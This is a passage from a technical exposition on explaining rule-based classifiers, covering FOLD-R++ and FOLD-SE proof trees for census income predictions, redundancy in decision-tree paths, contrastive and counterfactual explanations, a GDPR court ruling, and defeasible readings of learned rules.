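Suppose the farmer is instead a teacher at a private school and everything else stays the same. None of the three rules fires, so the program predicts an income above $50,000, and the justification consists of these three failures.

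```
low                              NO    A1, A2 and A3 fail
├─ A1: not married               YES
│      not ab3                   NO    ab3 holds
│      ├─ gain > 6849            YES   7000
│      ├─ age > 20               YES   35
│      ├─ not ab1                YES   education level is 13
│      └─ not ab2                YES   gain is not above 27828
├─ A2: married                   NO
└─ A3: farming_or_fishing        NO
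```

Only the first failure contains what we would normally call a reason for a high income. The other two show that the teacher isn't married and doesn't farm, and a reader could think that both help the teacher earn more. The explanation includes them because every rule has to fail for any negative prediction. The thirteen-rule program would need five such failures.

The software calls these failures rebuttals and prints one for each rule. In the documentation's example about cars, the program has four rules for its positive label, so a car with the other label gets four rebuttals. The documentation recommends choosing the more common label as the positive one. In the census data that is `=<50k`, so the learner produces rules for the lower incomes. Most people therefore get a short proof, and only the minority get the longer justifications.

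### Valid proofs of wrong predictions

On the test records, the thirteen-rule program has an accuracy of 0.86 and a precision of 0.88 for the label `=<50k`. This precision means that about 12 in every 100 people the program labels as low earners are not low earners, even though the proof of each label follows correctly from the rules.

The tree does not distinguish these people from the other 88. If two 18-year-olds have identical entries but only one has a salary of $60,000, both get person 30's tree, because salary is not among the features. The probability that the label is true depends on how often the rules hold in the population, and the proof does not include that frequency.

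According to the codebook, 76.07% of the people in the full data set are low earners, so a program that labelled everybody `=<50k` would be right about 76% of the time. The learned rules cut the error from about 24% to 14%. The codebook also lists results from the 1990s for sixteen other learning methods, the best of which had an error of 14.05% on records without missing values. Those results come from different test records, but they suggest that a good part of the remaining error is due to what the census didn't ask about, and that better rules alone would not remove it.

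In Wang and Gupta's system, a Python interpreter makes the predictions, and s(CASP) produces the justification on request. Both run the same rules, so the proof tree can count as an explanation of the Python result, provided the two systems treat every record alike. They could differ on missing entries. FOLD-R++ treats a missing number as a category, so both "at most 12" and "more than 12" are false for it, and s(CASP) would have to do the same. A user can guard against a mismatch by comparing the label s(CASP) proves with the one Python predicted.

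### From thirteen rules to two

The thirteen-rule program is one of many that FOLD-R++ could have produced. In a test with ten different splits, it learned 16.8 rules on average, and Wang and Gupta say in the FOLD-SE paper that the rules change significantly when a small part of the training data changes. Person 30's label could stay the same from one split to the next while the exceptions in the proof changed. In the nine-rule program, the proof has one exception to check instead of two.

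Most of those rules do little. Apart from A1 and A2, no rule in the nine-rule program covers more than two test records, and five of them cover none. Wang and Gupta call this the long-tail effect and attribute it to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. FOLD-SE counters it in two ways. It scores literals with a different measure of how mixed the groups are, based on Gini impurity, and it discards any rule that covers too few training examples. The default minimum is 0.5% of them. On the census data it learned this program:

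```
B1  low :- not married, gain =< 6849.
B2  low :- married, gain =< 5013, education =< 12.
```

B1 proves person 30's label from two facts, with no exceptions to check. The teacher's justification is reduced to two failures, a gain above 6,849 and not being married. The survey weight and the exception for unmarried people no longer appear. FOLD-SE found almost the same two rules in all ten splits, with small changes in the cutoffs, so a person whose capital gain is close to a cutoff could get a different label from the rules learned on another split.

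| Results on the census data | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FOLD-R++, average of ten splits | 16.8 | 0.84 |
| FOLD-SE, average of ten splits | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| RIPPER, an older rule learner | 41.4 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | none to read | 0.87 |

FOLD-R++'s additional rules thus made its proofs longer without making them more reliable. On a data set of brain-wave recordings, however, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.67 when FOLD-SE reduced the average number of rules from 69.1 to 5.1.

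A short proof can also be valid when the label is wrong. B1 and B2 have a precision of 0.86 and together cover 5,455 test records, so the program gives roughly 760 people a valid two- or three-line proof of a false statement about their income. Because the proof has so few conditions, it may look more like a general truth than the thirteen-rule version did.

FOLD-SE's treatment of missing numbers can also lead readers to misread a rule. Its program for the *Titanic* predicts that a woman in third class died if her fare was "not at most 23.25". This condition covers unknown fares as well as fares above 23.25, because FOLD-SE treats "at most 23.25" as false when the fare is missing. The program would therefore predict that a third-class woman with no recorded fare died, and the missing entry would be one of the reasons.

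The software's wording covers this case by stating that the fare should be greater than 23.25 or missing. This wording appears in the justification for predicting that a passenger called Mrs. James survived. Both rules for predicting death fail, the first because she is a woman and the second because her third-class fare was 7.0. Someone reading the second failure might think that she survived because her ticket was cheap.

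### A confidence value beside the rule

None of these trees tells the reader how often its rule is right. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *CON-FOLD*, say that FOLD's rules can mislead for this reason, because they look definitive even when they have counterexamples. Their algorithm extends *FOLD-RM* (2022), the version of FOLD-R++ for more than two labels, and attaches a confidence to each rule that concludes a label:

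p = (n₊ + Z²/2) / (n + Z²)

Here n is the number of training examples the rule covers, n₊ is how many of them have the rule's label, and Z is 3 by default. The extra terms pull the value towards 0.5 when there are few examples. A rule that covers one example and gets it right has a confidence of 5.5/10, or 0.55, although its raw success rate is 100%. A rule that is right for 98 of 100 examples has a confidence of 0.94, and one that is right for 9,800 of 10,000 has 0.98.

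For the *Titanic*, CON-FOLD learned that passengers who were not female died, with a confidence of 0.9, and that female passengers survived, with a confidence of 0.97. It learned a rule for each outcome because FOLD-RM picks the most common remaining label each time it learns a rule. A survivor therefore gets a positive proof, whereas FOLD-SE's program could produce only a list of failures. The survival rule still has to check that the first rule does not apply.

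The confidence applies to the whole rule, after its exceptions are taken into account. If rule 1 had a confidence of 0.9, that figure would be for everyone the rule covers, and it might be quite wrong for people like person 30 or for widows of 70. McGinness and Baumgartner deliberately give no confidence to the exceptions themselves, so an exception based on two training examples would look as reliable in the tree as one based on a thousand. The rule's confidence is also calculated from the same examples that the algorithm used to choose the rule's conditions, so it may be too high for new cases.

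McGinness and Baumgartner also use the values to shorten proofs. They remove an exception from a rule if doing so lowers the rule's confidence by less than a set threshold, and they drop rules whose confidence is too low. On a data set about the layout of printed pages, this cut the average number of rules from 65.1 to 4.1, while accuracy fell from 0.967 to 0.94.

Another change in CON-FOLD is relevant to `ab6`. After learning a rule, FOLD-RM and FOLD-R++ keep all the negative examples, while CON-FOLD removes those the rule wrongly covered. In the invented table above, CON-FOLD would remove the 20 unmarried higher earners along with the 400 low earners. No unmarried people would then remain when it looked for exceptions to rule 2, so it would have no reason to create `ab6`. McGinness and Baumgartner did not test this on the census data, so the effect there is an inference from the algorithm.

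### The comparison with XGBoost in 2025

Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification*, ran both algorithms on the census data again. FOLD-R++ learned five rules for the label and eight for exceptions, and reached 84.1% accuracy. FOLD-SE learned two rules and reached 84.7%. These results agree well with the earlier ones.

Murthy and colleagues compared FOLD-SE with XGBoost on seven other data sets, treating each as having several possible labels. Both scored 100% on one, and FOLD-SE scored higher on the other six. On a data set of glass samples, FOLD-SE scored 100% against XGBoost's 72%, using 13 rules and 5 exceptions. They conclude that a classifier can become more accurate and more explainable at the same time.

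Earlier tests give reason for caution. On a data set of dried beans, Murthy and colleagues report 99.23% for FOLD-SE and 93.2% for XGBoost. In the FOLD-SE paper, Wang and Gupta had reported nearly the same result for XGBoost on the same data, 0.93, but only 0.90 for FOLD-SE, about nine points lower. Rule learners don't usually have such an advantage. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) finds that modern rule learners struggle to match even CART, a standard method for growing a single decision tree, although the best version of its own rule learner does better. In *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, Wielinga and Heyninck (2025) also take the view that symbolic methods do not always predict as well as opaque ones. They keep the opaque classifier and use FOLD-R++'s rules to correct its uncertain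 predictions and explain them.

The jump may come from an ID column that Murthy and colleagues added when they prepared the files for FOLD-SE's website. If a file groups its records by label, the ID reveals the label, and a rule such as "ID at most 50" would be nearly perfect on the test records but useless on a new bean. It is unclear whether this happened, because the only learned rules they print are the two for the census data. The bean program has only nine rules and two exceptions, so reading it would show whether any condition uses the ID.

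## Decision-tree paths and rules that name more than the prediction needs

FOLD-SE made the census program's proofs shorter by learning fewer rules. But even a short rule can test a feature whose value makes no difference to the prediction. This can happen in a decision tree, where each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, with the tests along the path as its body and the label at the leaf as its head.

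Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. Written as rules, it looks like this:

```
T1  skips :- long.
T2  reads :- short, new_thread.
T3  skips :- short, follow_up, unknown_author.
T4  reads :- short, follow_up, known_author.
```

For a short follow-up message from a known author, T4 fires and the trace lists three conditions. The second, that the message is a follow-up, is unnecessary, because T2 would have fired and predicted the same thing if the message had started a new thread. A reader of the trace might also think that being a follow-up counted toward the prediction that the person reads the message. Being a follow-up can only count against that prediction, because the tree predicts that the person reads every short message that starts a thread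 but only some short follow-ups.

### Sufficient reasons and changes that flip the label

To say exactly what is unnecessary, we need a definition of a sufficient reason. Let κ(x) be the label that the classifier gives to a case x, and let v be the case we want to explain, with the label c = κ(v). A set X of features is sufficient for the prediction if every case that agrees with v on those features gets the same label:

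for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it. For the short follow-up from a known author, the only abductive explanation is {length, author}.

A contrastive explanation concerns change. A set Y of features can alter the prediction if some case differs from v only on features in Y and gets another label:

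for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Y is a contrastive explanation if removing any feature from it makes it lose this property. The message has two contrastive explanations, {length} and {author}, because either lengthening it or hiding its author would be enough to get it skipped.

"Smallest" in these definitions means only that no feature can be removed, so one case can have several abductive explanations of different sizes. Izza and colleagues show how to find one for a decision tree in polynomial time. Finding one with the fewest features is NP-hard, and no known method for that is fast on every tree.

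The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. For example, the prediction for a long follow-up from an unknown author has more than one sufficient reason. T1 fires, and its trace has a single condition, the length. The length is therefore one abductive explanation, and {thread, author} is another, because T3 would apply to a short version of the same message. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length, thread} and {length, author}. A sender who saw only "skipped because it is long" might shorten the message, and the tree would still predict that the reader skips it.

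### Testing whether a literal can go

Izza and colleagues' test compares the path a case followed with every path that leads to a different label. Two paths clash on a feature if no value of that feature satisfies the conditions of both. T4 clashes with T1 on length and with T3 on author. If an explanation keeps at least one clashing feature for each of these paths, no case that satisfies the explanation can get a different label.

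```
1  shorten(path):
2    keep = all features tested on path
3    for each feature f tested on path:
4      remove f from keep
5      if some path to another label has no clash
           with path on the features in keep:
6        put f back
7    return keep
```

Line 2 starts with every feature in the trace. Lines 3 and 4 remove one feature at a time. Line 5 checks for a path to another label that the remaining features don't exclude, and line 6 restores the feature if there is one. For T4, removing the length means T1 is no longer excluded, so line 6 restores the length. The thread can be removed because T1 still conflicts on length and T3 on author. Removing the author means T3 is no longer excluded, so line 6 restores the author. The procedure returns {length, author}.

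Trying each feature once is enough. If the features in `keep` exclude every path to another label, adding more features can't undo that, so a feature that was necessary earlier stays necessary as the set shrinks. Line 5 takes one pass through the tree, so the total time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

When the path contains numerical conditions, the shortened explanation can keep those conditions in place of the person's exact values. Izza and colleagues give a tree that predicts whether someone will reoffend. For a person aged 25, with prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the shortened explanation omits the record of juvenile crimes and keeps a range of prior offences and an age of at most 25. The person learns more from this than from being told that being exactly 25 was part of a sufficient reason.

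### How long a path can get

There is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the reason it contains. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that is true when at least one of m inputs is true, such as an alarm that sounds if any of m sensors detects smoke. A decision tree has to test the sensors one after another. A "yes" ends the path with the label "alarm", while a "no" leads to the next sensor. If only the last sensor detects smoke, the path has m conditions:

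no, no, no, ..., no, yes

The final "yes" is sufficient by itself. With 50 sensors, the trace has 50 conditions, although the abductive explanation has only one. Reordering the tests only changes which sensor comes last, so every tree that computes the function, including the smallest, has such a path. A separate rule for each sensor, under which the alarm sounds if that sensor detects smoke, would avoid the problem.

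Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it tests at least one feature that an abductive explanation can omit. To see how common redundant paths are, they trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI (IAI). IAI is designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six.

| Average over the trees | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paths that are redundant | 32.1% | 46.9% |
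| Share of possible cases on those paths | 20.1% | 37.7% |

For some data sets, the redundant paths covered 89% of possible cases with IAI and 98% with ITI. These figures count every combination of feature values equally, including ones that no real person has, so the share of actual cases could be quite different.

The census data that FOLD-R++ used was among the 67 datasets. IAI's tree for it had 42 paths. A third of these were redundant, and on average a quarter of the features on the redundant paths were unnecessary. A deeper ITI tree for the same data had a path of 16 tests with an abductive explanation of only five features. But the data has 14 features, so that path must test some of them more than once, and part of the reduction comes from merging repeated tests.

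Izza and colleagues checked 24 trees published as examples in textbooks, surveys and other papers, and all of them had at least one redundant path. Redundant paths also occur in trees that a program has optimized to be small. In one such tree, which classifies tic-tac-toe boards, six of the eight paths are redundant. The longest path tests five squares when two would be enough.

Removing the redundancy takes almost no time. IAI took an average of 70 seconds to learn a tree, and shortening its explanations took 0.06 seconds. Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, we shouldn't call decision trees interpretable until we have computed those explanations.

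### What the full path still records

A full path is still correct, though. The three conditions of T4 are sufficient for the prediction, and they are the ones the tree tested, so someone who wants to know what the classifier did should get all three.

The shorter explanation can even name features that the classifier never tested. For one tic-tac-toe board, the tree tests the middle, top-left and bottom-left squares. The bottom-right and top-right squares, which it does not test, are also an abductive explanation, since their contents guarantee the label whatever is on the other squares. Izza and colleagues consider such an explanation of little use for understanding the path, so they restrict their method to features that the path tests.

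A shortened explanation also depends on rules it doesn't mention. We can drop T4's thread condition only because T2 gives the same label to short messages that start a thread. If someone later changed T2, "short and from a known author" might no longer guarantee that label, even though T4 would still be correct for the messages it covers. A developer repairing the program therefore needs the full path.

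A person who has to act on the prediction may be better off with a shorter explanation that omits unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues give the example that these conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. The problem arises when people assume that every condition the classifier tested was needed for the prediction.

### When two rules give different labels

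A decision tree sends each case down one path, so exactly one of its rules fires. Many rule learners instead produce a decision set, an unordered collection of rules in which several can fire for the same case. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) examine when a person can read an explanation directly from such rules. Their example has four rules, shown here with the rules and labels renamed.

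```
K1  yes :- salary > 0, size ≠ 140, age > 10, blue, weight > 80.
K2  yes :- salary > 0, size = 140.
K3  yes :- salary > 0, weight > 90.
K4  no  :- size > 120, weight < 85.
```

The example also includes background knowledge about which cases are possible, for instance that people have a salary exactly when they are 18 or older.

Two rules have a negative overlap if they give different labels and some possible case satisfies the conditions of both. K2 and K4 overlap in this way, because both fire for a person with a salary, a size of 140 and a weight of 80. K3 and K4 don't overlap, because no weight is both above 90 and below 85.

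A literal is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its rule and the background knowledge. In K1, `age > 10` is locally redundant because anyone with a salary is at least 18. A literal is globally redundant if it doesn't follow in this way, but other rules already give the same label to the cases that removing it would add. In K1, `size ≠ 140` is globally redundant because without it K1 would also cover some people of size 140 who have a salary, and K2 already covers all of them. The thread test in T4 is globally redundant for the same reason.

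Negative overlap can make an explanation false, whereas redundant literals make it too long. Suppose a person has a salary, a size of 140 and a weight of 95. K2 fires, K4 doesn't, and the label is "yes". A reader who sees K2 would naturally conclude that the salary and size guarantee this label. But if the weight were 80, K4 would fire too, and the label would depend on how the classifier settles conflicts, such as by voting or preferring the more specific rule. If it chose K4, the label would be "no". The weight therefore belongs in the explanation, although K2 doesn't include it.

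With four rules we can find this by hand. In general, we must consider every case that agrees with the person on the chosen features, work out which rules fire, and apply the method for settling conflicts. If the choice leaves twenty yes-or-no features open, there are more than a million such cases. A solver can search them without listing them all, but someone reading the rules can't. Siala and colleagues point to an earlier proof that finding an abductive explanation is NP-hard for decision lists, whose rules the classifier tries in a fixed order.

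For rules that test features for exact values, they also prove when the problem does not arise. If the rule that fired has no negative overlap with any other, its features are sufficient for the prediction. If the whole set has no negative overlap and the rule has no redundant literals, its features are an abductive explanation, which a reader can copy from the rule.

Siala and colleagues then checked whether common toolkits produce such rules. They used Orange, a data-mining program that learns decision sets; Boomer, which learns large groups of rules that vote; and two tree learners, scikit-learn and IAI. Boomer ran on its own collection of data sets, and the others ran on data from the UCI repository. They gave a solver one hour to analyse each result.

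| Learner | Rule sets or trees | Exceeded the hour | Conflicting pairs | With local redundancy | With global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 127 | 12 | 50% | 1 | 13 |
| Boomer | 180 | 16 | 99% | 6 | 20 |
| scikit-learn, classification | 196 | 21 | none possible | 123 | 175 |
| IAI, classification | 177 | 0 | none possible | 82 | 135 |

Among pairs of rules with different labels, each percentage is the average share that could fire for the same case. The share was half for Orange's decision sets, which had 175 rules on average, and nearly 100% for Boomer's. Siala and colleagues expected this of Boomer, because it gets its accuracy by adding up the votes of many overlapping rules. A single Boomer rule therefore explains only one of the votes.

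The rules in a tree never conflict, but all 175 scikit-learn classification trees that finished within the hour contained a globally redundant literal. On average, a third of their literals were globally redundant, compared with a tenth in the affected IAI trees. Trees that predict a number had almost no global redundancy, because two leaves rarely give exactly the same value. They did have local redundancy, which can arise when a path tests a feature against one cutoff and later against a stricter one.

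Similar conflicts occur between explanations of opaque models. The Anchors method explains a single prediction of any classifier with a rule meant to be sufficient for that prediction. Siala and colleagues generated such rules for four kinds of model on three data sets and found contradictory pairs in all twelve combinations. For one model of the census data, 565 rules formed 3,195 conflicting pairs. Two people could therefore receive different predictions, each with a supposedly sufficient reason, even though both reasons apply to some third person. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the rule pairs with different predictions conflicted, and conflicts tended to be rarer for the more accurate models.

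### The minimal reasons for person 30

The census program that FOLD-R++ learned has no negative overlap, because its five main rules all give the label `=<50k`. Its proofs can still contain unnecessary conditions, as person 30 shows. This person is unmarried and 18 years old, with an education level of 7 and no capital gain. We also need the capital loss, which the proof tree doesn't show, and will assume that it is 0. These are the relevant rules from Wang and Gupta, in shortened notation:

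```
Rule 1  low  if  not married, not ab4, not ab5
Rule 2  low  if  education =< 12, gain =< 5013,
                 not ab6, not ab8
ab1          if  age =< 20
ab2          if  education =< 10, gain =< 7978
ab3          if  gain > 27828, gain =< 34095
ab4          if  gain > 6849, not ab1, not ab2, not ab3
ab5          if  age =< 27, education > 12,
                 loss > 1974, loss =< 2258
ab6          if  not married
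ab8          if  conditions that include education =< 8
                 and a loss above 1672
```

Rules 3 to 5 all require an education level above 12 and a capital gain above 5,013.

The proof tree starts with `not married`, the first condition of rule 1, but the prediction doesn't need marital status. An education level of 7 and a capital gain and loss of 0 are enough to determine the label. If the person is unmarried, `ab4` fails because there is no capital gain and `ab5` fails because the education level is too low, so rule 1 fires. If the person is married, the limits on education and gain in rule 2 hold, `ab6` fails because of the marriage, and `ab8` fails because there is no capital loss, so rule 2 fires and gives the same label.

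Education and capital gain are both necessary in this set. If education could vary, a married person with a bachelor's degree would get the other label, and if capital gain could vary, so would a married person with a gain of $6,000. Capital loss is in the set only to rule out the exception `ab8`, so it is needed only if a married person with education level 7 and no capital gain could meet all of that exception's conditions.

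There are other sufficient sets, and some of them do include marital status.

| Features held at person 30's values | Why the label stays the same |
|---|---|
| Education, capital gain, capital loss | Rule 1 covers the unmarried, rule 2 the married |
| Marital status, capital gain, capital loss | Rule 1 fires, since `ab4` needs a gain and `ab5` a loss |
| Marital status, age, education | Rule 1 fires, since `ab1` prevents `ab4`, and `ab5` needs more education |
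| Marital status, age, capital loss | Rule 1 fires, since `ab1` prevents `ab4`, and `ab5` needs a loss |

The proof tree includes marital status, capital gain, age and education. That is one feature more than the prediction needs, because we could leave out either age or capital gain.

No feature appears in all four rows, so no single change can flip the prediction. Whichever feature we change, at least one row remains intact and still guarantees the label. Two changes can be enough:

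- Marriage and an education level above 12
- Marriage and a capital gain above $5,013
- An age above 20 and a capital gain of $10,000
- An education level above 12 and a capital loss of $2,000

Each pair is a contrastive explanation. Together, the pairs show that marriage would change person 30's label only in combination with something else. The most likely misreading of the tree is that marriage alone would change the label.

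These pairs describe the program's behavior and aren't evidence that losing money on investments or getting married would raise anyone's salary. In the last pair, the prediction changes to the higher income group partly because the person reports an investment loss. The learned rule probably reflects that people who report such losses own investments.

### Searching for changes with s(CASP)

s(CASP) can search for such changes because its dual rules state how a conclusion can fail. Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues (2024) use this in *Counterfactual Generation with Answer Set Programming*, which introduces a framework called CFGS. A counterfactual explanation describes an altered case that gets the desired label. It differs from a contrastive explanation in that it gives the new values as well as the features to change. CFGS takes rules from a learner and uses s(CASP) to find an alternative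 world in which the unwanted prediction no longer follows.

We can follow the idea with FOLD-SE's two census rules, B1 for unmarried people and B2 for married people. To avoid the label `low`, a case has to make both rules fail. The duals of B1 offer two ways for it to fail, marriage or a gain above 6,849. An unmarried person with a gain above 6,849 has already escaped B2, which applies only to married people. A married person also needs a gain above 5,013 or an education level above 12. Person 30 therefore has three options:

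1. Stay unmarried and have a capital gain above $6,849.
2. Marry and have a capital gain above $5,013.
3. Marry and reach an education level above 12.

The first option changes only one feature. In the thirteen-rule program the same change has no effect, because `ab1` exempts everyone aged 20 or under from the exception for large gains. The two programs come from the same census data and have similar accuracy, but person 30 could get the other label with a single change in only one of them. A counterfactual that is correct for one program can therefore be wrong for another that predicts income just as well.

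Some changes also can't be made separately. An 18-year-old who left school after eleventh grade can't get a bachelor's degree and still be 18. *CoGS* (2024), a later framework by Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, searches for a sequence of steps from the unwanted outcome to the desired one in which each change respects the causal dependencies between features. For person 30, a dependency could require the age to rise with the education level. The option of marriage and a degree would still work, since the person's age doesn't affect it in either program. But CoGS can respect only the dependencies in its rules, so without a rule linking age and education, it would accept an 18-year-old graduate as an answer.

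Contrastive questions can also concern the program itself. *Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs* (Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch, 2023) defines answers to "why P and not Q?", where P is in the answer set and Q isn't. The definition relies on counterfactual reasoning about the program, so an answer can include a rule. The constraint that kept the old donkey from being a musician was an answer of this kind. An answer about features is more useful to person 30, and one about rules is more useful to whoever maintains the program.

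### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The difference between a trace and a contrastive explanation can matter in law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer's finances were not good enough.

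The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing rights.

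If a lender used a program like the census one, a proof tree would meet the first part of this well, because it shows the rule that the program applied and the person's data that the rule tested. Whether it is concise and intelligible depends on the tree. The two-line proof from B1 might pass once translated into ordinary language, but a list of five failed rules with exceptions called `ab4` and `ab8` comes close to the step-by-step description that the court found inadequate.

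Unlike a contrastive explanation, the tree doesn't show the customer how different data would have changed the result. But a minimal explanation can't simply replace the tree. The set {education, capital gain, capital loss} guarantees person 30's label, but a person given only that list would not learn that the program had used their marital status. An explanation that followed the ruling closely would include both the fact that the program applied a rule for unmarried people and the fact that marriage alone would not have changed the result.

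## When one learned rule is really an exception to another

Rules taken from a decision tree contain no exception predicates, but people may still read exceptions into them. Suppose a classifier prints these three rules for telling an infection from an allergy:

```
M1  infection :- fever.
M2  allergy   :- fever, rash.
M3  infection :- fever, rash, stiff_neck.
```

Most readers would take M1 as a default, M2 as an exception to it, and M3 as an exception to the exception. But if a patient has all three symptoms, all three rules fire, and an ordinary logic program would derive both infection and allergy. Madzime and Meyer (2026), in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning*, ask when it is logically justified to read the rules as a default and its exceptions. Their rules are abstract ("a gives 1", "a and b give 0" and "a, b and c give 1"), and the symptoms here are only an illustration.

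### The most specific rule wins

One rule is more specific than another if its body contains all the other's literals and at least one more. Madzime and Meyer use this to settle conflicts, with a method they call Most Specific Wins:

1. Collect the rules that fire for the case.
2. Discard a rule if a more specific one also fires.
3. Return the label of the rules that remain, or abstain if no rule fired.

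| Patient | Rules that fire | Rule that remains | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and stiff neck, no rash | M1 | M1 | Infection |
| Fever and rash, no stiff neck | M1, M2 | M2 | Allergy |
| All three symptoms | M1, M2, M3 | M3 | Infection |

The third step works only if the remaining rules give the same prediction. Suppose the classifier had learned just two rules, "fever gives infection" and "rash gives allergy", and a patient has both symptoms. Both rules fire and neither is more specific, so both remain and the classifier abstains. We could equally well call either rule an exception to the other.

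Madzime and Meyer exclude such conflicts with a condition called strict global exception closure. If two rules with opposite labels can fire for the same case (a negative overlap), one must be more specific than the other. M1 to M3 meet this condition. Checking it means comparing the rules in pairs, so 38 rules need at most 703 comparisons.

Closure guarantees that the remaining rules agree. All of them fired for the same case, so any two with opposite labels would have a negative overlap. One would then be more specific than the other, and the second step would have discarded the less specific rule.

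The two conflicting rules meet the condition if we replace "rash gives allergy" with M2. A rash then matters only for patients with a fever, and a patient with a rash alone gets no label.

The condition can also reject a known exception. The rules "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" fail it because neither body contains the other's literal. Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, handle this example by adding a third statement, that penguins are typically birds. Closure does not use such background knowledge, so to pass, the second rule would have to include both bird and penguin in its body.

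### Ranking the rules by how exceptional they are

Closure ensures that the classifier can settle its conflicts. To determine whether M2 is also an exception in a logical sense, Madzime and Meyer translate each rule into a statement about what is typical, such as "typically, if a patient has a fever, it is an infection". This is consistent with "typically, if a patient has a fever and a rash, it is not an infection". If both were strict if-then statements, they would imply that nobody has a fever and a rash.

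A conclusion that follows from a set of such statements is called a defeasible entailment because further information can overturn it. The translation uses the KLM framework, named after Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Researchers have proposed several definitions of defeasible entailment, and Haldimann, Beierle and Kern-Isberner (2025), in *Inductive inference from weakly consistent belief bases*, point out that none is generally accepted as the best. Madzime and Meyer therefore compare their classifier with three of them.

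All three definitions sort the rules into ranks, from ordinary to exceptional. To find the ranks, we treat the rules as strict if-then statements, with "allergy" meaning "not infection", and look for rule bodies that the statements make impossible. We then drop every rule whose body is possible and repeat with the rest.

| Round | Rules in force | Body that is possible | Bodies that are impossible |
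|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M1, M2, M3 | Fever | Fever and rash; all three symptoms |
| 1 | M2, M3 | Fever and rash | All three symptoms |
| 2 | M3 | All three symptoms | None |

In round 0, M1 and M2 together imply that a patient with a fever and a rash is both infected and not infected. A patient with a fever alone causes no contradiction. The rank of a rule's body is the first round in which that body is possible, so the bodies of M1, M2 and M3 have ranks 0, 1 and 2.

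A reader can find the same numbers without this logic. If a rule is more specific than one or more rules with the opposite label, its exception depth is one more than the greatest depth among those rules. Otherwise, its depth is 0. M1 has depth 0, M2 has depth 1 because it is more specific than M1, and M3 has depth 2 because it is more specific than M2.

Madzime and Meyer prove that depth and rank are equal under closure if every rule covers at least one case that triggers none of the more specific rules with the opposite label. The layers of exceptions a person sees in the printed rules are then the same layers the logic uses.

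*Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) ranks defaults with an answer-set program. A choice rule guesses a rank for each default, constraints reject inconsistent guesses, and a minimization step finds the lowest ranks that work. The program answers queries only about single literals, so a query about fever and rash together would need an extension.

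### Three definitions and one label

Lehmann and Magidor introduced rational closure, which accepts "typically, if A then B" when A has a lower rank than "A and not B". The description of the patient with a fever and a rash but no stiff neck has rank 1. Adding "infection" raises the rank to 2, because M2 still forbids this combination in round 1. Adding "allergy" leaves it at 1. Rational closure therefore concludes that the patient has an allergy, as the classifier does.

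The other two definitions imagine the patient with each label in turn and compare the rules that each version would break. For the patient with all three symptoms, the comparison looks like this:

| Rank | Rules broken if it is an infection | Rules broken if it is an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | M3 |
| 1 | M2 | None |
| 0 | None | M1 |

Lexicographic closure and System W both choose infection, and both start from the highest rank at which the two versions differ, which here is 2. Lexicographic closure (Lehmann 1995, *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*) prefers the version that breaks fewer rules at that rank. System W (Komo and Beierle 2020, *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*) prefers a version only if the other breaks all the same rules at that rank and at least one more.

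The definitions can give different results for other sets of rules. If birds typically fly and have beaks, and penguins don't fly, it doesn't follow under rational closure that penguins have beaks, because they count as abnormal birds in every respect. That conclusion does follow under the other two definitions. Lehmann traces the difference to two readings of a default. "Birds fly" can mean that typical birds fly, or that we should presume any bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary.

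Counting broken rules and comparing sets of broken rules can also give different results. Suppose a classifier has the rules "fever gives infection", "chills give infection" and "rash gives allergy", and a patient has all three symptoms. The label "infection" breaks one rule and "allergy" breaks two, so lexicographic closure concludes infection. System W gives no label, because neither set of broken rules contains the other. Rational closure also gives no label. These rules fail exception closure, so the methods are not guaranteed to agree.

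Madzime and Meyer prove that using closure and removing the useless rules described below eliminates the disagreement. When every feature of a case is known and the classifier labels it, all three definitions entail that label and not the other. If no rule fires, none of them entails either label.

Madzime and Meyer argue that agreement across three definitions shows that the result comes from the structure of the classifier and not from a quirk of one formalism. But the definitions are not independent. Casini, Haldimann and Meyer (2025) explain in *Reasoning in Defeasible Description Logics with System W and Lexicographic Inference* that System W keeps every conclusion of rational closure, and lexicographic closure keeps every conclusion of both. If rational closure entails the classifier's label, the other two must as well, so most of the support for the argument comes from the proof for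 rational closure.

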